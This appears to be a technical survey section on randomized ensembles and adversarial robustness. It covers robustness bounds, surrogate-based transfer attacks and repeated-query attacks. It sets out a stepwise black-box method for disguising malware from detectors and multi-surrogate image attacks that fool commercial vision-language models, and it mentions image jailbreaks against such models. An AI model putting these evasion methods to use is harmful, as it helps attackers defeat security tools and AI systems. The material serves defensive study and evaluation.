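Dbouk and Shanbhag, who designed ARC, found the exact condition for a random mixture of two networks to be more robust than the better one in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. They sort the inputs into five groups by what the attacker can do with them. The table also gives made-up shares of inputs in each group for two pools. In the table, $p$ is the probability of drawing network 1.

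| What the attacker can do with the input | Chance of success | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either network, but never both with the same change | the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ | 20% | 4% |
| Fool both with the same change | 1 | 25% | 41% |
| Fool only network 1 | $p$ | 5% | 5% |
| Fool only network 2 | $1-p$ | 10% | 10% |
| Fool neither | 0 | 40% | 40% |

In both pools, network 1 has an adversarial risk of $R_1 = 0.50$ and network 2 has a risk of $R_2 = 0.55$. The pools differ in the share $s$ of inputs in the top row, where the attacker has to guess which network will answer. Mixing beats the better network exactly when

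$$s > |R_1 - R_2|$$

and the best mixture is then half and half, with a risk of

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2 - s}{2}.$$

For pool A, this gives (0.50 + 0.55 − 0.20)/2 = 0.425, which is better than 0.50. For pool B, an even mixture gives 0.505, so the defender should always use network 1. The networks in pool B are individually as robust as those in pool A, but a single change to the input usually fools both of them.

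The defender should either mix the two networks evenly or always use network 1, the better one. Suppose the defender starts with an even mixture and shifts a little probability $d$ to network 1. The attacker gains $d \times s$, because it now aims at network 1 wherever it has to guess. The defender gains $d \times (R_2 - R_1)$ from using the better network more often. Both gains grow at a constant rate until $p = 1$, so no uneven mixture that favors network 1 can beat both the even mixture and network 1 alone.

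This is consistent with the early example, where the best mixture used network A with probability 1/3 and network B with probability 2/3. Mixing helped there only because the attacker had to choose one target for all inputs. Suppose instead that the attack on B works on a particular half of the inputs and the attacker can check in advance which ones. The attacker then aims at B on those inputs and at A on the rest, and succeeds with probability 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. Always using B gives the same risk, and no mixture does better.

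### How much a larger pool could gain

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extended the condition to mixtures of any size. For each input, the matching penny gap is the total probability of all the networks that the attacker can fool individually, minus the largest total probability of networks that it can fool with a single change. If three networks are equally likely, and the attacker can fool any two of them at once but never all three, the gap is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

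The mixture's adversarial risk equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. The mixture is therefore more robust than its best member exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. For an even mixture of two networks, this reduces to Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also worked out the most that a pool could gain. Number the $M$ networks from the most robust to the least, so that $R_1 \le R_2 \le \dots \le R_M$. Whatever probabilities the defender chooses, the mixture's risk is at least

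$$\min_{k}\; \frac{R_k}{k}.$$

The formula is easiest to understand when the defender draws each of the $k$ most robust networks with probability $1/k$. An attacker who targets only the weakest of them can fool it on a share $R_k$ of inputs, so the risk is at least $R_k/k$. The proof shows that unequal probabilities can't bring the risk below the smallest value of $R_k/k$ over all $k$. Some pools reach this bound, so no tighter one can be derived from the members' individual risks alone. But a pool can reach it only if the attacker can't gain by fooling several networks with one change. For risks of 0.50 and 0.55 the bound is 0.275, well below pool A's 0.425.

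The bound explains why BAT failed. The second network in a BAT pair has no robustness of its own, so $R_2 = 1$. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's earlier tests on CIFAR-10, the first network had 42.4% accuracy under ARC, or a risk of 0.576. The bound is the smaller of 0.576 and 1/2, so no choice of probabilities could have raised the pair's robust accuracy above 50%.

The actual pair had even less room, because it drew network 1 about 90% of the time. The attacker can fool network 1 on 57.6% of images, leaving at most a 10% chance of a correct answer. On the remaining 42.4% it can fool network 2, leaving a 90% chance. The pair's accuracy is therefore at most

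$$0.576 \times 0.1 + 0.424 \times 0.9 \approx 43.9\%.$$

An even mixture could in theory have done better, but it would have beaten network 1 only if, on more than 42.4% of all images, the attacker could fool network 1 but could not fool both networks with the same change. Those images would have to make up nearly three quarters of the ones on which the attacker can fool network 1, which seems unlikely because network 2 is easy to fool.

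The choice of probabilities was another warning sign. With two networks, an uneven mixture can't be better than every other option, because the risk changes linearly between the even mixture and either network alone. If a test shows that robustness peaks at a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, it must be measuring something other than the true risk.

The bound can also be far higher than the accuracy an ensemble achieves under attack. Three DVERGE networks with no robustness of their own could in theory reach 66.7% accuracy together, but the ARC attack reduced their accuracy to 14.9%.

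### Choosing the probabilities

A randomized ensemble is never less robust than its weakest member, so mixing networks that are about equally robust can do little harm. An averaged ensemble has no such guarantee. Suppose two networks score the same two inputs, and a positive score means a correct answer. Network 1 gives them +1 and −3, and network 2 gives them −3 and +1. Each network is right on one input, but their average score is −1 on both, so the averaged ensemble is wrong on both. Dbouk and Shanbhag use this example to show that averaging can be worse than using either network, but they don't claim that averaged ensembles are generally weaker.

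With three networks, the defender needs to compare only ten sets of probabilities. Three of them always use a single network, three split the probability evenly between two networks, and one gives each network 1/3. The last three give one network 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. MTDeep's probabilities of 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665 aren't on this list because MTDeep assumed that the attacker would use the same attack on every image.

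For larger pools, comparing every candidate takes too long. Dbouk and Shanbhag use the fact that the adversarial risk is a convex function of the probabilities, which means that it has no false minimum where a search could get stuck. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with equal probabilities.
2. Attack every training image, aiming at the current mixture.
3. Record the share $g_i$ of attacked images that each network $i$ gets wrong.
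4. Lower each network's probability by a small multiple of $g_i$, then adjust the probabilities so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 with smaller changes, and keep the best probabilities found.

The result approaches the best possible mixture for the training images if the attack in step 2 always finds the worst allowed change. No practical attack on image networks guarantees that, so the algorithm can choose the wrong probabilities.

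### BARRE: five networks at the running cost of one

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, a boosting algorithm for training randomized ensembles. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the one before it and trains on adversarial examples aimed at the whole current mixture, including itself. BARRE recalculates the probability of choosing each network every ten passes through the training data.

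BARRE differs from BAT mainly by including the new network in the attack. It is designed to keep every member's risk low while increasing the number of images on which the attacker has to guess.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, under a version of ARC with a budget of 8/255. The middle column is for a random draw among separately trained networks, the baseline Dbouk and Shanbhag had recommended earlier. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to answer one query.

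| Network design | One network | Random draw, trained separately | Random draw, BARRE | Operations per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, pool of 5 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 47.4 | 81 million |
| MobileNetV1, pool of 5 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 312 million |
| ResNet-18, pool of 4 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 52.1 | 1.1 billion |

The five ResNet-20 networks gained 5.4 points in robustness over one network, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73.2% to 76.3%. Most of the gain in robustness came from mixing separately trained networks. BARRE's special training added 1.6 points for ResNet-20 and less than 1 point for the other designs.

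The bound allows a much larger gain. The least robust of the five ResNet-20 networks had 37.0% accuracy under attack, or a risk of 0.63. Dividing that by five gives a risk of about 0.126, or 87% robust accuracy. But the mixture classifies only 76.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy can't exceed that. It could therefore have gained up to 34 points over a single network, and it gained less than a sixth of that.

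The five BARRE networks had an average accuracy of 39.8% when attacked individually, while their even mixture had 47.4%, so the average matching penny gap was about 7.5 points. On average, the attacker's best single change fooled about seven eighths of the networks that it could have fooled one at a time. The separately trained networks were individually more robust, at 42.1% on average, but their gap was only 3.7 points. BARRE's networks were less robust individually, but their weaknesses overlapped less, which made their mixture slightly more robust than the mixture of separately trained networks.

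A mixture of two BARRE networks was 44.4% accurate under attack, while the individual networks were 42.0% and 41.2% accurate. By the two-network formula, the attacker had to guess on about 5.6% of images. It could fool each network on at least 58% of images.

These calculations take the measured accuracies as exact, though a stronger attack could lower them. The original ARC left the five-network BARRE pool with 48.1% accuracy, and going through the networks in random order lowered this to 47.4%. Attacks that average over the networks left almost 50%. The result for the separately trained pool is more reliable, since the mixture can't be less robust than its weakest member and all five members were about 42% accurate. A better attack might erase most of the pool's gain, but couldn't show it to be as weak as BAT unless the members were much weaker than they appeared.

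BARRE's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation per query. An averaged ensemble of four ResNet-20 networks trained with Zhang and colleagues' margin-boosting method was 46.3% accurate. Four BARRE networks, with one drawn at random for each query, were 46.4% accurate and needed a quarter of the computation. Five MobileNetV1 networks sampled the same way were also more robust than a single ResNet-18, which needs more than three times as much computation. The defender still has to train and store every network in the pool.

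### Replacing the mixture with a fixed rule

A defender who can run every network on each query may not need randomness. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, for problems with two classes, every random classifier has a deterministic counterpart whose adversarial risk is no higher. For a randomized ensemble, the counterpart is a weighted vote of the same networks, with a suitable threshold.

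To see why, let $q(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers "positive" to input $x$. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, a fixed rule can answer "positive" whenever $q(x) > t$. Suppose the attacker can lower $q$ to 0.3 on an input whose true class is positive. The random classifier then errs 70% of the time. The fixed rule errs for every threshold from 0.3 upward, which is 70% of the possible thresholds. The same match holds for negative inputs and for every other value of $q$. Averaging over all inputs gives

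$$R(\text{random classifier}) = \int_0^1 R(\text{fixed rule with threshold } t)\, dt.$$

An average can't be lower than every number that goes into it, so at least one threshold gives a risk no higher than the random classifier's.

With two equally likely networks, there are only two rules to compare. One answers "positive" if either network does, and the other only if both do. The mixture's risk is the average of the two rules' risks. In the example with L and R, the "either" rule has a risk of 1. The "both" rule has a risk of 1/2 and never answers "positive", because L and R never do so together. The mixture's risk is therefore 3/4. The example shows that a mixture can beat both of its members, but the "both" rule beats the mixture here even though it ignores its input.

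This is consistent with the condition for two networks, which compares a mixture only with its own members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which every straight-line boundary has a risk of at least 1/3, but a coin flip between two of them has a risk of 1/4. An "either" or "both" rule would do at least as well as the coin flip, but its boundary would have a corner, so a defender restricted to straight lines can't use it. If the defender's set of classifiers contains the "either" and "both" combinations of all its members, randomizing over the set does no better than its best member.

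Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' result is also consistent with Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a penalty for each changed input.

Neither theorem settles what happens with trained networks. A network of limited size, trained by gradient descent, may never learn the combined rule on its own. The defender can always build the rule by running all the members, but this loses the saving in computation that made the random draw attractive.

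### Fixing the random draws in advance

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to remove randomness. The defender makes $T$ random draws once, before deployment, and reuses them for every query. The system runs the classifier with each draw and takes a majority vote, so the same input always gets the same answer.

Their theorem assumes two classes and a finite number $N$ of allowed changes to each input. The defender chooses a safety margin $m$ and a small probability of failure $\delta$, and makes

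$$T = \frac{100}{m^2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

draws. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fixed classifier's adversarial risk is then at most $\delta$ plus the share of inputs on which the attacker had at least a $1/2 - m$ chance of fooling the random classifier. The logarithm is there because the same draws must produce a correct majority for every change that the attacker might try.

The strength of this guarantee depends on how the risk is spread over the inputs. If the attacker has a 40% chance of success on every input, a margin of 0.05 reduces the fixed classifier's risk to almost zero. If the attacker has a 50% chance on 80% of inputs and no chance on the rest, the random classifier's risk is again 40%, but the theorem guarantees only that the fixed classifier's risk is at most about 80%. An even mixture of two networks is a bad case for this method because the attacker's chance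 is exactly one half wherever it has to guess.

The theorem requires too many draws to be practical for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each value can change by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, it has up to 17 options, so $N$ can be as large as $17^{3072}$. A margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1% would then require about 87 million draws. The constant of 100 is probably larger than necessary, but even a constant of 1 would require about 870,000.

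Ahmadi and colleagues did not rely on the theorem in their experiment, which used only 11 draws. They started from a defense by Dong and Xu that replaces three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer with random ones and redraws them for every query. Instead of redrawing the filters, they fixed 11 random sets and trained a separate network around each. On CIFAR-10, a majority vote of the 11 networks was 63.0% accurate under PGD attack, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws using Dong and Xu's method.

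This suggests that redrawing the filters added little, but one system had 11 separately trained networks and the other had one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redrawing. The attacks may also have been weak. The vote of 11 networks was 67.0% accurate under AutoAttack and 66.0% under FGSM, even though AutoAttack combines four attacks and should be at least as strong as FGSM's single gradient step. The true robust accuracy could therefore be well below 63%.

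### More than two classes

When there are more than two classes, as in most real image classifiers, an equally good fixed rule is no longer guaranteed to exist. For example, suppose three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1.9, and an attacker can move each input by a distance of up to 1. The attacker can move any two of the inputs to the same point, but no point is within reach of all three.

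A fixed classifier can give only one label to each point in a common region, so it is wrong there for at least one of the two inputs that the attacker can move to that point. At most one of the three inputs is safe, and the best possible risk is 2/3. Now suppose there are two classifiers. In the region that classes 1 and 2 share, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2. In the region for classes 2 and 3, they output 2 and 3, and in the region for classes 3 and 1, they output 3 and 1. The attacker can fool either classifier on every input, so each has a risk of 1 alone. But on each input, the change that fools one leaves the other correct, so choosing between them with a fair coin flip has a risk of 1/2, lower than the best fixed classifier's 2/3.

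With two classes this can't happen, because two of the three inputs would share a class and a fixed classifier could protect both. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies such conflicts for data made up of separate points. It constructs several multiclass data sets on which randomizing significantly lowers the best possible risk, and identifies three structural conditions the data must meet for randomizing to help.

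These examples depend on inputs from different classes being close enough for the attacker to move them to the same point. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* notes that an optimal deterministic classifier always exists if the classes are far enough apart. In that case, any benefit from mixing comes from the limits of the networks the defender can train and run.

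## Why different networks fail on the same input

Even in BARRE's pool, a single change to an input fooled, on average, most of the networks that the attacker could fool at all. That attacker knew every network's weights, but attackers often don't need them, because adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. This transfer limits how much a defender gains by adding networks to a pool.

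### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer, a tester makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, sends them to the target and counts how many fool it. MTDeep's payoff tables contain measurements of this kind. The transfer rate depends on which images the tester includes in the total. Suppose 60 out of 100 altered images fool the surrogate, and 45 of those 60 also fool the target. The transfer rate is 45% if the total is all 100 images, or 75% if it is only the 60 that fooled the surrogate.

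Whether an attack transfers between networks also depends on the attacker's goal. Two networks may both misclassify an image of a cat but give it different wrong labels. Yanpei Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that examples designed to produce a chosen wrong label on one network almost never produced that label on another. Examples designed to fool several networks at once did so much more often.

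Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer scores between pairs of image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for another model to use. Attacks built on a large encoder from the DINOv2 family scored 0.31 on an encoder from the CLIP family, while attacks in the reverse direction scored only 0.13.

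### Shared clues and similar boundaries

One explanation for transfer is that different networks learn the same patterns from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed photographs slightly until a network misclassified them, for example classifying a dog as a cat. They then relabelled each picture with the class the network had assigned. The new labels looked wrong to people, but new networks trained on these pictures classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The small changes must have contained patterns that are associated with real cats, even though people don't notice them.

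Neural networks learn some patterns that are useful for prediction but fragile, because an attacker can insert them without exceeding the perturbation budget. Networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, so inserting them can fool several networks at once.

The other common explanation is that the networks' decision boundaries often lie in similar places, because networks that do well on the same data have to separate the same classes. This also explains why larger changes transfer better. Suppose an image is 1 unit from network A's boundary and 1.2 units from network B's, and the shortest paths to the two boundaries are 30° apart. A step of length $s$ toward A's boundary also moves the image $s \cos 30° \approx 0.87s$ toward B's. An attack that stops just past A's boundary fools only A, but one that continues to 1.2/0.87, or about 1.4 units, fools both.

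The two explanations are compatible, because networks that rely on the same patterns will tend to have similar boundaries. Both suggest that transfer should be weaker between networks that process images differently. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), attacks on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, succeeded 55.4% of the time when the surrogate was LLaVA's own image encoder and 19.6% of the time when it was DINOv2.

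### One perturbation for many networks

An attacker who doesn't know the target can attack several surrogates together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as

$$\min_{x'} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L(f_i(x'), y_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_T$ are the surrogates and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. This is expectation over transformation with networks in place of image alterations. The attacker treats the unknown target as one more draw from a large population of networks and looks for a change that works on most of them.

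A randomized ensemble draws its answer from its member networks, so an image that fools every member also fools the ensemble. The attacker doesn't have to know that the target is an ensemble.

Averaging over surrogates helps because each surrogate's gradient mixes a direction that works on many networks with quirks of its own. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the averaging of gradients from different crops of an image, and the same algebra applies to different surrogates. If one surrogate's quirks have variance $\sigma^2$ and the quirks of different surrogates have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance left after averaging $K$ surrogates is at most

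$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\right).$$

If the surrogates' quirks are unrelated, using three surrogates cuts the variance to a third. If the quirks have a correlation of 0.5, three surrogates cut it only to 67% and four to 62.5%, and no number of surrogates can cut it below 50%. An attacker therefore gains more from dissimilar surrogates than from near copies. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports a related effect, in which adding a network of a given type to the surrogates strengthened the attack against targets of that type.

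According to *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), early attacks averaged the surrogates' outputs, while later ones reduced the differences between surrogates or adjusted their weights. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of many ordinary networks conflict so much that their average shrinks toward zero and the attack stalls. They searched instead for an image close to a low point of every surrogate's loss, in a region where each loss is fairly flat. Small shifts change the loss little in a flat region, so the image is more likely to also fool an unseen network with a slightly different loss.

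They drew up to 64 surrogates from a varied set of image classifiers and attacked seven others with a budget of 8/255. The success rate followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

so each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 to 64 surrogates helped as much as going from one to two. Success against DiffPure, the defense that cleans images with a diffusion model, also rose by more than 30%, although the surrogates were ordinary classifiers and the attack never computed a gradient through the purifier.

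This rule describes the measurements, but Liu and colleagues' theory doesn't establish it. Their theorem assumes a very large $T$ and surrogates drawn independently from one population. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, it gives an average gap of about 1,176 between the loss achieved with 64 surrogates and the best possible loss, while the measured losses lay roughly between 0 and 10. Liu and colleagues treat the theorem only as a sign that the attack converges. The rule must also stop holding eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

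### Training networks to fail differently

If networks fail together because they learn the same patterns, a defender can try to make them learn different ones. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains the members of an averaged ensemble together and rewards them for spreading probability differently across the wrong answers. On a picture of a cat, one network might give the probability it doesn't assign to "cat" to "dog", and another might give it to "frog". For two networks, the reward is $\log(1-c^2)$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors of wrong-answer probabilities, so it is highest when the vectors are perpendicular. A further term stops the networks from becoming so confident that they have no probability left for the wrong answers.

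Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) instead penalized networks whose loss gradients point in similar directions. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) was meant to defend against black-box attackers, who depend on transfer. Transferability reduced smooth (TRS) training, which Yang, Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a penalty for large gradients near each image. Without this penalty, two networks might have perpendicular gradients at the original image but similar ones a short distance away.

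DVERGE targets the fragile patterns directly. It takes a picture of a dog and changes it slightly until one network's internal activations resemble those for a cat. It then trains the other networks to classify the changed picture as a dog. Each network learns to ignore patterns that fool the others, but it may still rely on fragile patterns of its own.

Better attacks often showed that these methods were less robust than they had appeared. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defenses, including ADP, even though their designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. ARC later showed that tests with averaged attacks had also overestimated the robustness of randomized ensembles trained with ADP, TRS and DVERGE.

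Giving networks different gradients offers little protection, for a simple geometric reason. Suppose $k$ networks have perpendicular gradients of equal size, and the attacker may move the image a straight-line distance of $\epsilon$. Moving it that far along the sum of the gradients moves it $\epsilon/\sqrt{k}$ along each one. Fooling three networks at once therefore takes a budget only $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times as large as fooling one. Undefended networks usually fail well below the standard budgets, so the attacker can often fool all three within them. If the limit instead applies to each pixel separately and the networks rely on different pixels, the attacker may not need a larger budget at all, because changing one network's pixels doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change another's.

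An ensemble would be harder to attack if its networks had opposite gradients, but they can't have opposite gradients everywhere. If two networks both classify cats and dogs correctly, turning an image of a cat into an image of a dog must eventually change the classification from both networks.

### Moving targets as malware detectors

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four defenses against an attacker who uses transfer in this way. The task was to label a program as malicious or harmless from a list of binary features, such as whether it requests a particular permission.

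MTDeep used a pool of five neural networks. DeepMTD, a later version of Song and colleagues' private forks, took a vote among 20 altered copies of one network. Morphence used the most confident of four altered copies and replaced the copies after 1,000 queries. StratDef, designed by Rashid and Such, draws a model at random with probabilities chosen by an optimizer, as MTDeep does, but its pool contains different types of classifier. *StratDef* (2022) lists limiting transfer between models as one of its aims.

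They modeled two attackers. The black-box attacker sees only the answers. The gray-box attacker also has the training data and knows how the system represents programs. Neither knows which models the defense contains, or even that it is a moving target, so both are much weaker than a white-box attacker. The black-box transfer attack works as follows:

1. Send about 1,400 to 1,500 programs to the detector and record its answers.
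2. Train four surrogates on those answers: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network.
3. Change the features of a malicious program to fool one surrogate, then undo any change that might stop the program from working.
4. Keep the result only if it fools at least 75% of the surrogates, which means three of the four.
5. Send it to the detector.

The highest evasion rates against any defense were 96.3% on DREBIN and 96.1% on AndroZoo, which contain Android programs, and 42.3% on SLEIPNIR, which contains Windows programs. The Windows programs were harder to disguise because the attacker could add features to them but not remove any. Attacks that used one or more neural networks as surrogates had evasion rates of about 50% on the Android data, while attacks that used the varied surrogates with the 75% check exceeded 65% against most defenses.

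Part of that advantage comes from how Rashid and Such calculate the evasion rate. They divide the number of examples that evade the detector by the number that evade the surrogates, which excludes programs the attacker couldn't disguise well enough to fool the surrogates. If only half of the malicious programs fooled the surrogates, a 96% evasion rate would mean that 48% of all the programs evaded the detector. Testing against the surrogates is still useful to an attacker, who can do it privately and send only the examples most likely to work. Rashid and Such also altered only the feature lists and did not build working malware from them.

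### MTDeep used only one network

Rashid and Such found that MTDeep did poorly against every type of attack, though the peak rates aren't specific to it. To see whether choosing a network at random helped, they measured the repeat evasion rate by sending the same adversarial example 100 times and counting how often it got through. An example that fools two of five equally likely networks should get through about 40 times.

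MTDeep's repeat evasion rate was 100%. Rashid and Such found that this was because MTDeep always used the same network, not because each successful example fooled every network in the pool. MTDeep's answers hardly varied when they repeated a query, and its optimizer produced only pure strategies on these data, giving one network all the probability.

The optimizer may have been right to always use one network. Rashid and Such configured it for a setting where every input came from an attacker. In that setting, barring ties, always using one network is optimal only if the attack that fools it most often fools every other network at least as often. This condition didn't hold in the original digits game, where mixing networks helped. On the malware data, the available attacks must have transferred too well between networks, or one network must have been clearly stronger than the rest.

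The experiment therefore shows that MTDeep can stop being a randomized defense without its operator noticing, but not how well a real mixture of the five networks would have done.

### What held up against the malware attacks

StratDef's answers varied, so an example that evaded it once often failed later, except on DREBIN. Its average repeat evasion rate under the black-box transfer attack was 95% on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65.4% on AndroZoo. The black-box transfer attack evaded StratDef less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo, and the gray-box version failed on SLEIPNIR.

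Rashid and Such had more success with other attacks, including one that added features from harmless programs to malware, step by step, until the detector classified it as harmless. This attack often evaded StratDef and Morphence too when it started with the features most common in harmless programs. StratDef performed well overall, but its designers ran the test, and the attackers didn't know which models were in its pool. A white-box attacker could look for one change that fools all the models in the pool.

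Veto voting was the other defense that did well. It runs every model and labels a program malicious if any of them does, so an attacker has to fool them all. The black-box transfer attack never evaded veto voting on SLEIPNIR. On DREBIN, the black-box attack that borrows features from harmless programs evaded it only about 20% of the time. A majority vote of the same models gave little protection against that attack.

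But one mistaken model is also enough to block a harmless program. If five models each independently flag 2% of harmless programs, the veto rule flags $1 - 0.98^5 = 9.6\%$ of them. Rashid and Such found a high false-alarm rate and considered it unsuitable for malware detection. The rule also needs a safe answer for when the models disagree, which an image classifier with many classes usually doesn't have.

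### More surrogates against vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Attackers usually can't obtain the weights of commercial models, so they use public image encoders as surrogates, most often from the CLIP family, which is trained to match images with captions. The attacker picks a target image, such as a market scene, and alters another image slightly until the surrogates represent the two almost identically. The attack succeeds if the commercial model then describes the altered image much as it would describe the target.

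Two papers varied the number of surrogates. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP encoders as surrogates to attack six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies AI agents that make purchases based on what they see on a screen, used open vision-language models to attack GPT-4o. It reports only rounded figures.

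| Surrogates | Success against six models (%) | Success against GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 13 or 16 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 41 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 43 |
| 4 | 82.2 | 45 |

The 74.9% is for the best pair tested. In both cases the early additions helped a lot, but the fourth surrogate hardly helped at all. Nie and colleagues' fourth surrogate differed from one of the first three only in its training data, so it probably shared many of that network's quirks.

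Zhao and colleagues tested less similar surrogates by adding a DINOv2 encoder and a small vision-language model to an attack that used four CLIP encoders. The attack's success rate rose from 60% to 73% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 97% to 99% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The gain on Astra is uncertain because each rate comes from 100 image pairs, and the four-encoder attack succeeded 68% and 69% of the time in other tests in the same paper.

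The choice of surrogates can matter more than their number. The CLIP encoders divide an image into square patches and process each patch as a unit. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on older models, images made using two encoders with 32-pixel-wide patches fooled Claude 3.7 70% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% of the time. Images made using two encoders with 14-pixel patches fooled Claude only 6% of the time but Gemini 92%. Using four encoders with a mix of patch sizes fooled Claude 67% of the time and Gemini 97%, so an attacker who didn't know the target could do about as well as one who had picked the right pair for it.

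Better attack methods also achieve higher success rates with the same surrogates. Using the same three CLIP encoders, an earlier attack reached 46.2% on the six models in the table, while Nie and colleagues' attack reached 81.4%. Part of the gain came from the attack randomly switching off parts of each surrogate at every step, which makes a few surrogates act more like many. Without this, success fell to 71.2%.

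All of these rates depend on how testers define success. Nie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Zhao and colleagues required only 0.3. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also tried stricter thresholds on six commercial models. M-Attack succeeded only 2% to 22% of the time at a threshold of 0.8, whereas the paper that introduced it, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), had reported over 90% success on GPT-4o.

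An attacker may only need to cause a wrong answer, without closely matching the target. On questions about images, Nie and colleagues' altered images cut the average accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. These attacks mostly used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, their success rate on the six models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%.

Attacks transferred much less well when they had to do more than make a model misidentify an image. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a search for single images that would make a model comply with harmful requests. Across more than 40 models, these images rarely worked on models other than those they were made for. The paper suggests that how each model passes visual information to its language component matters. An attack that only has to cause a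 misidentification may depend less on that connection.

Nie and colleagues sent the same altered images to ten commercial models, and their attack's success rate ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. A defender who chose one of the ten uniformly at random for each image would be fooled at the average rate, 77.1%, compared with 62.3% for one who always used MiMo. Changing the probabilities could not bring the rate below MiMo's on these images, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest member.

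## Repeated attempts, and voting over many random draws

Researchers usually measure the robust accuracy of a randomized defense as if the attacker submitted each altered input only once. Many real attackers can submit the same input repeatedly, and each submission gives them another chance to fool the defense because the defender makes a new random draw for every query.

### One success is enough

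Suppose an altered image fools one of three equally likely networks. A single submission works with probability 1/3. Five submissions all fail with probability $(2/3)^5$, so the chance that at least one works is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 = \tfrac{211}{243} \approx 87\%.$$

If the defender had secretly picked one network and kept it, the image would get the same answer every time, so the attacker's chance of success would stay at 1/3 however often they sent it.

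Adding networks only delays the attacker. With ten networks, an image that fools only one of them has a 10% chance of succeeding on each submission and a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 submissions. The same figures apply to a BAT pair that draws its second network 10% of the time, because PGD can fool that network on almost any image. At the 53% repeat evasion rate that Rashid and Such measured for StratDef on Windows programs, at least one of three submissions would succeed about 90% of the time.

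Retries can also reverse the case for mixing. In pool A, the earlier example with two networks, an even mixture had an adversarial risk of 0.425 and the better network alone had 0.50. The attacker could fool both networks at once on 25% of inputs, and had an even chance on another 35%. After $n$ submissions, the mixture's risk is

$$0.25 + 0.35\,(1-2^{-n}),$$

which is already 0.51 for $n=2$. With unlimited submissions it approaches 0.60, the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool at least one network. A randomized ensemble is therefore at best as robust as its weakest member against an attacker who can keep trying.

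Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness to repeated attempts the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. If a defense draws fresh randomness for each query and labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. A version that draws its randomness once and reuses it has the same expected accuracy on the first query, and repeating the query doesn't lower it.

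Robust accuracy is usually reported as a single figure, which doesn't show how much retries help an attacker. That depends on how the errors are spread across images. If a defense has 60% robust accuracy, the attacker might have a 40% chance of success on every image, in which case only 0.6% of images would survive ten submissions. Or the attacker might always succeed on 40% of images and never on the rest, in which case retries wouldn't help at all.

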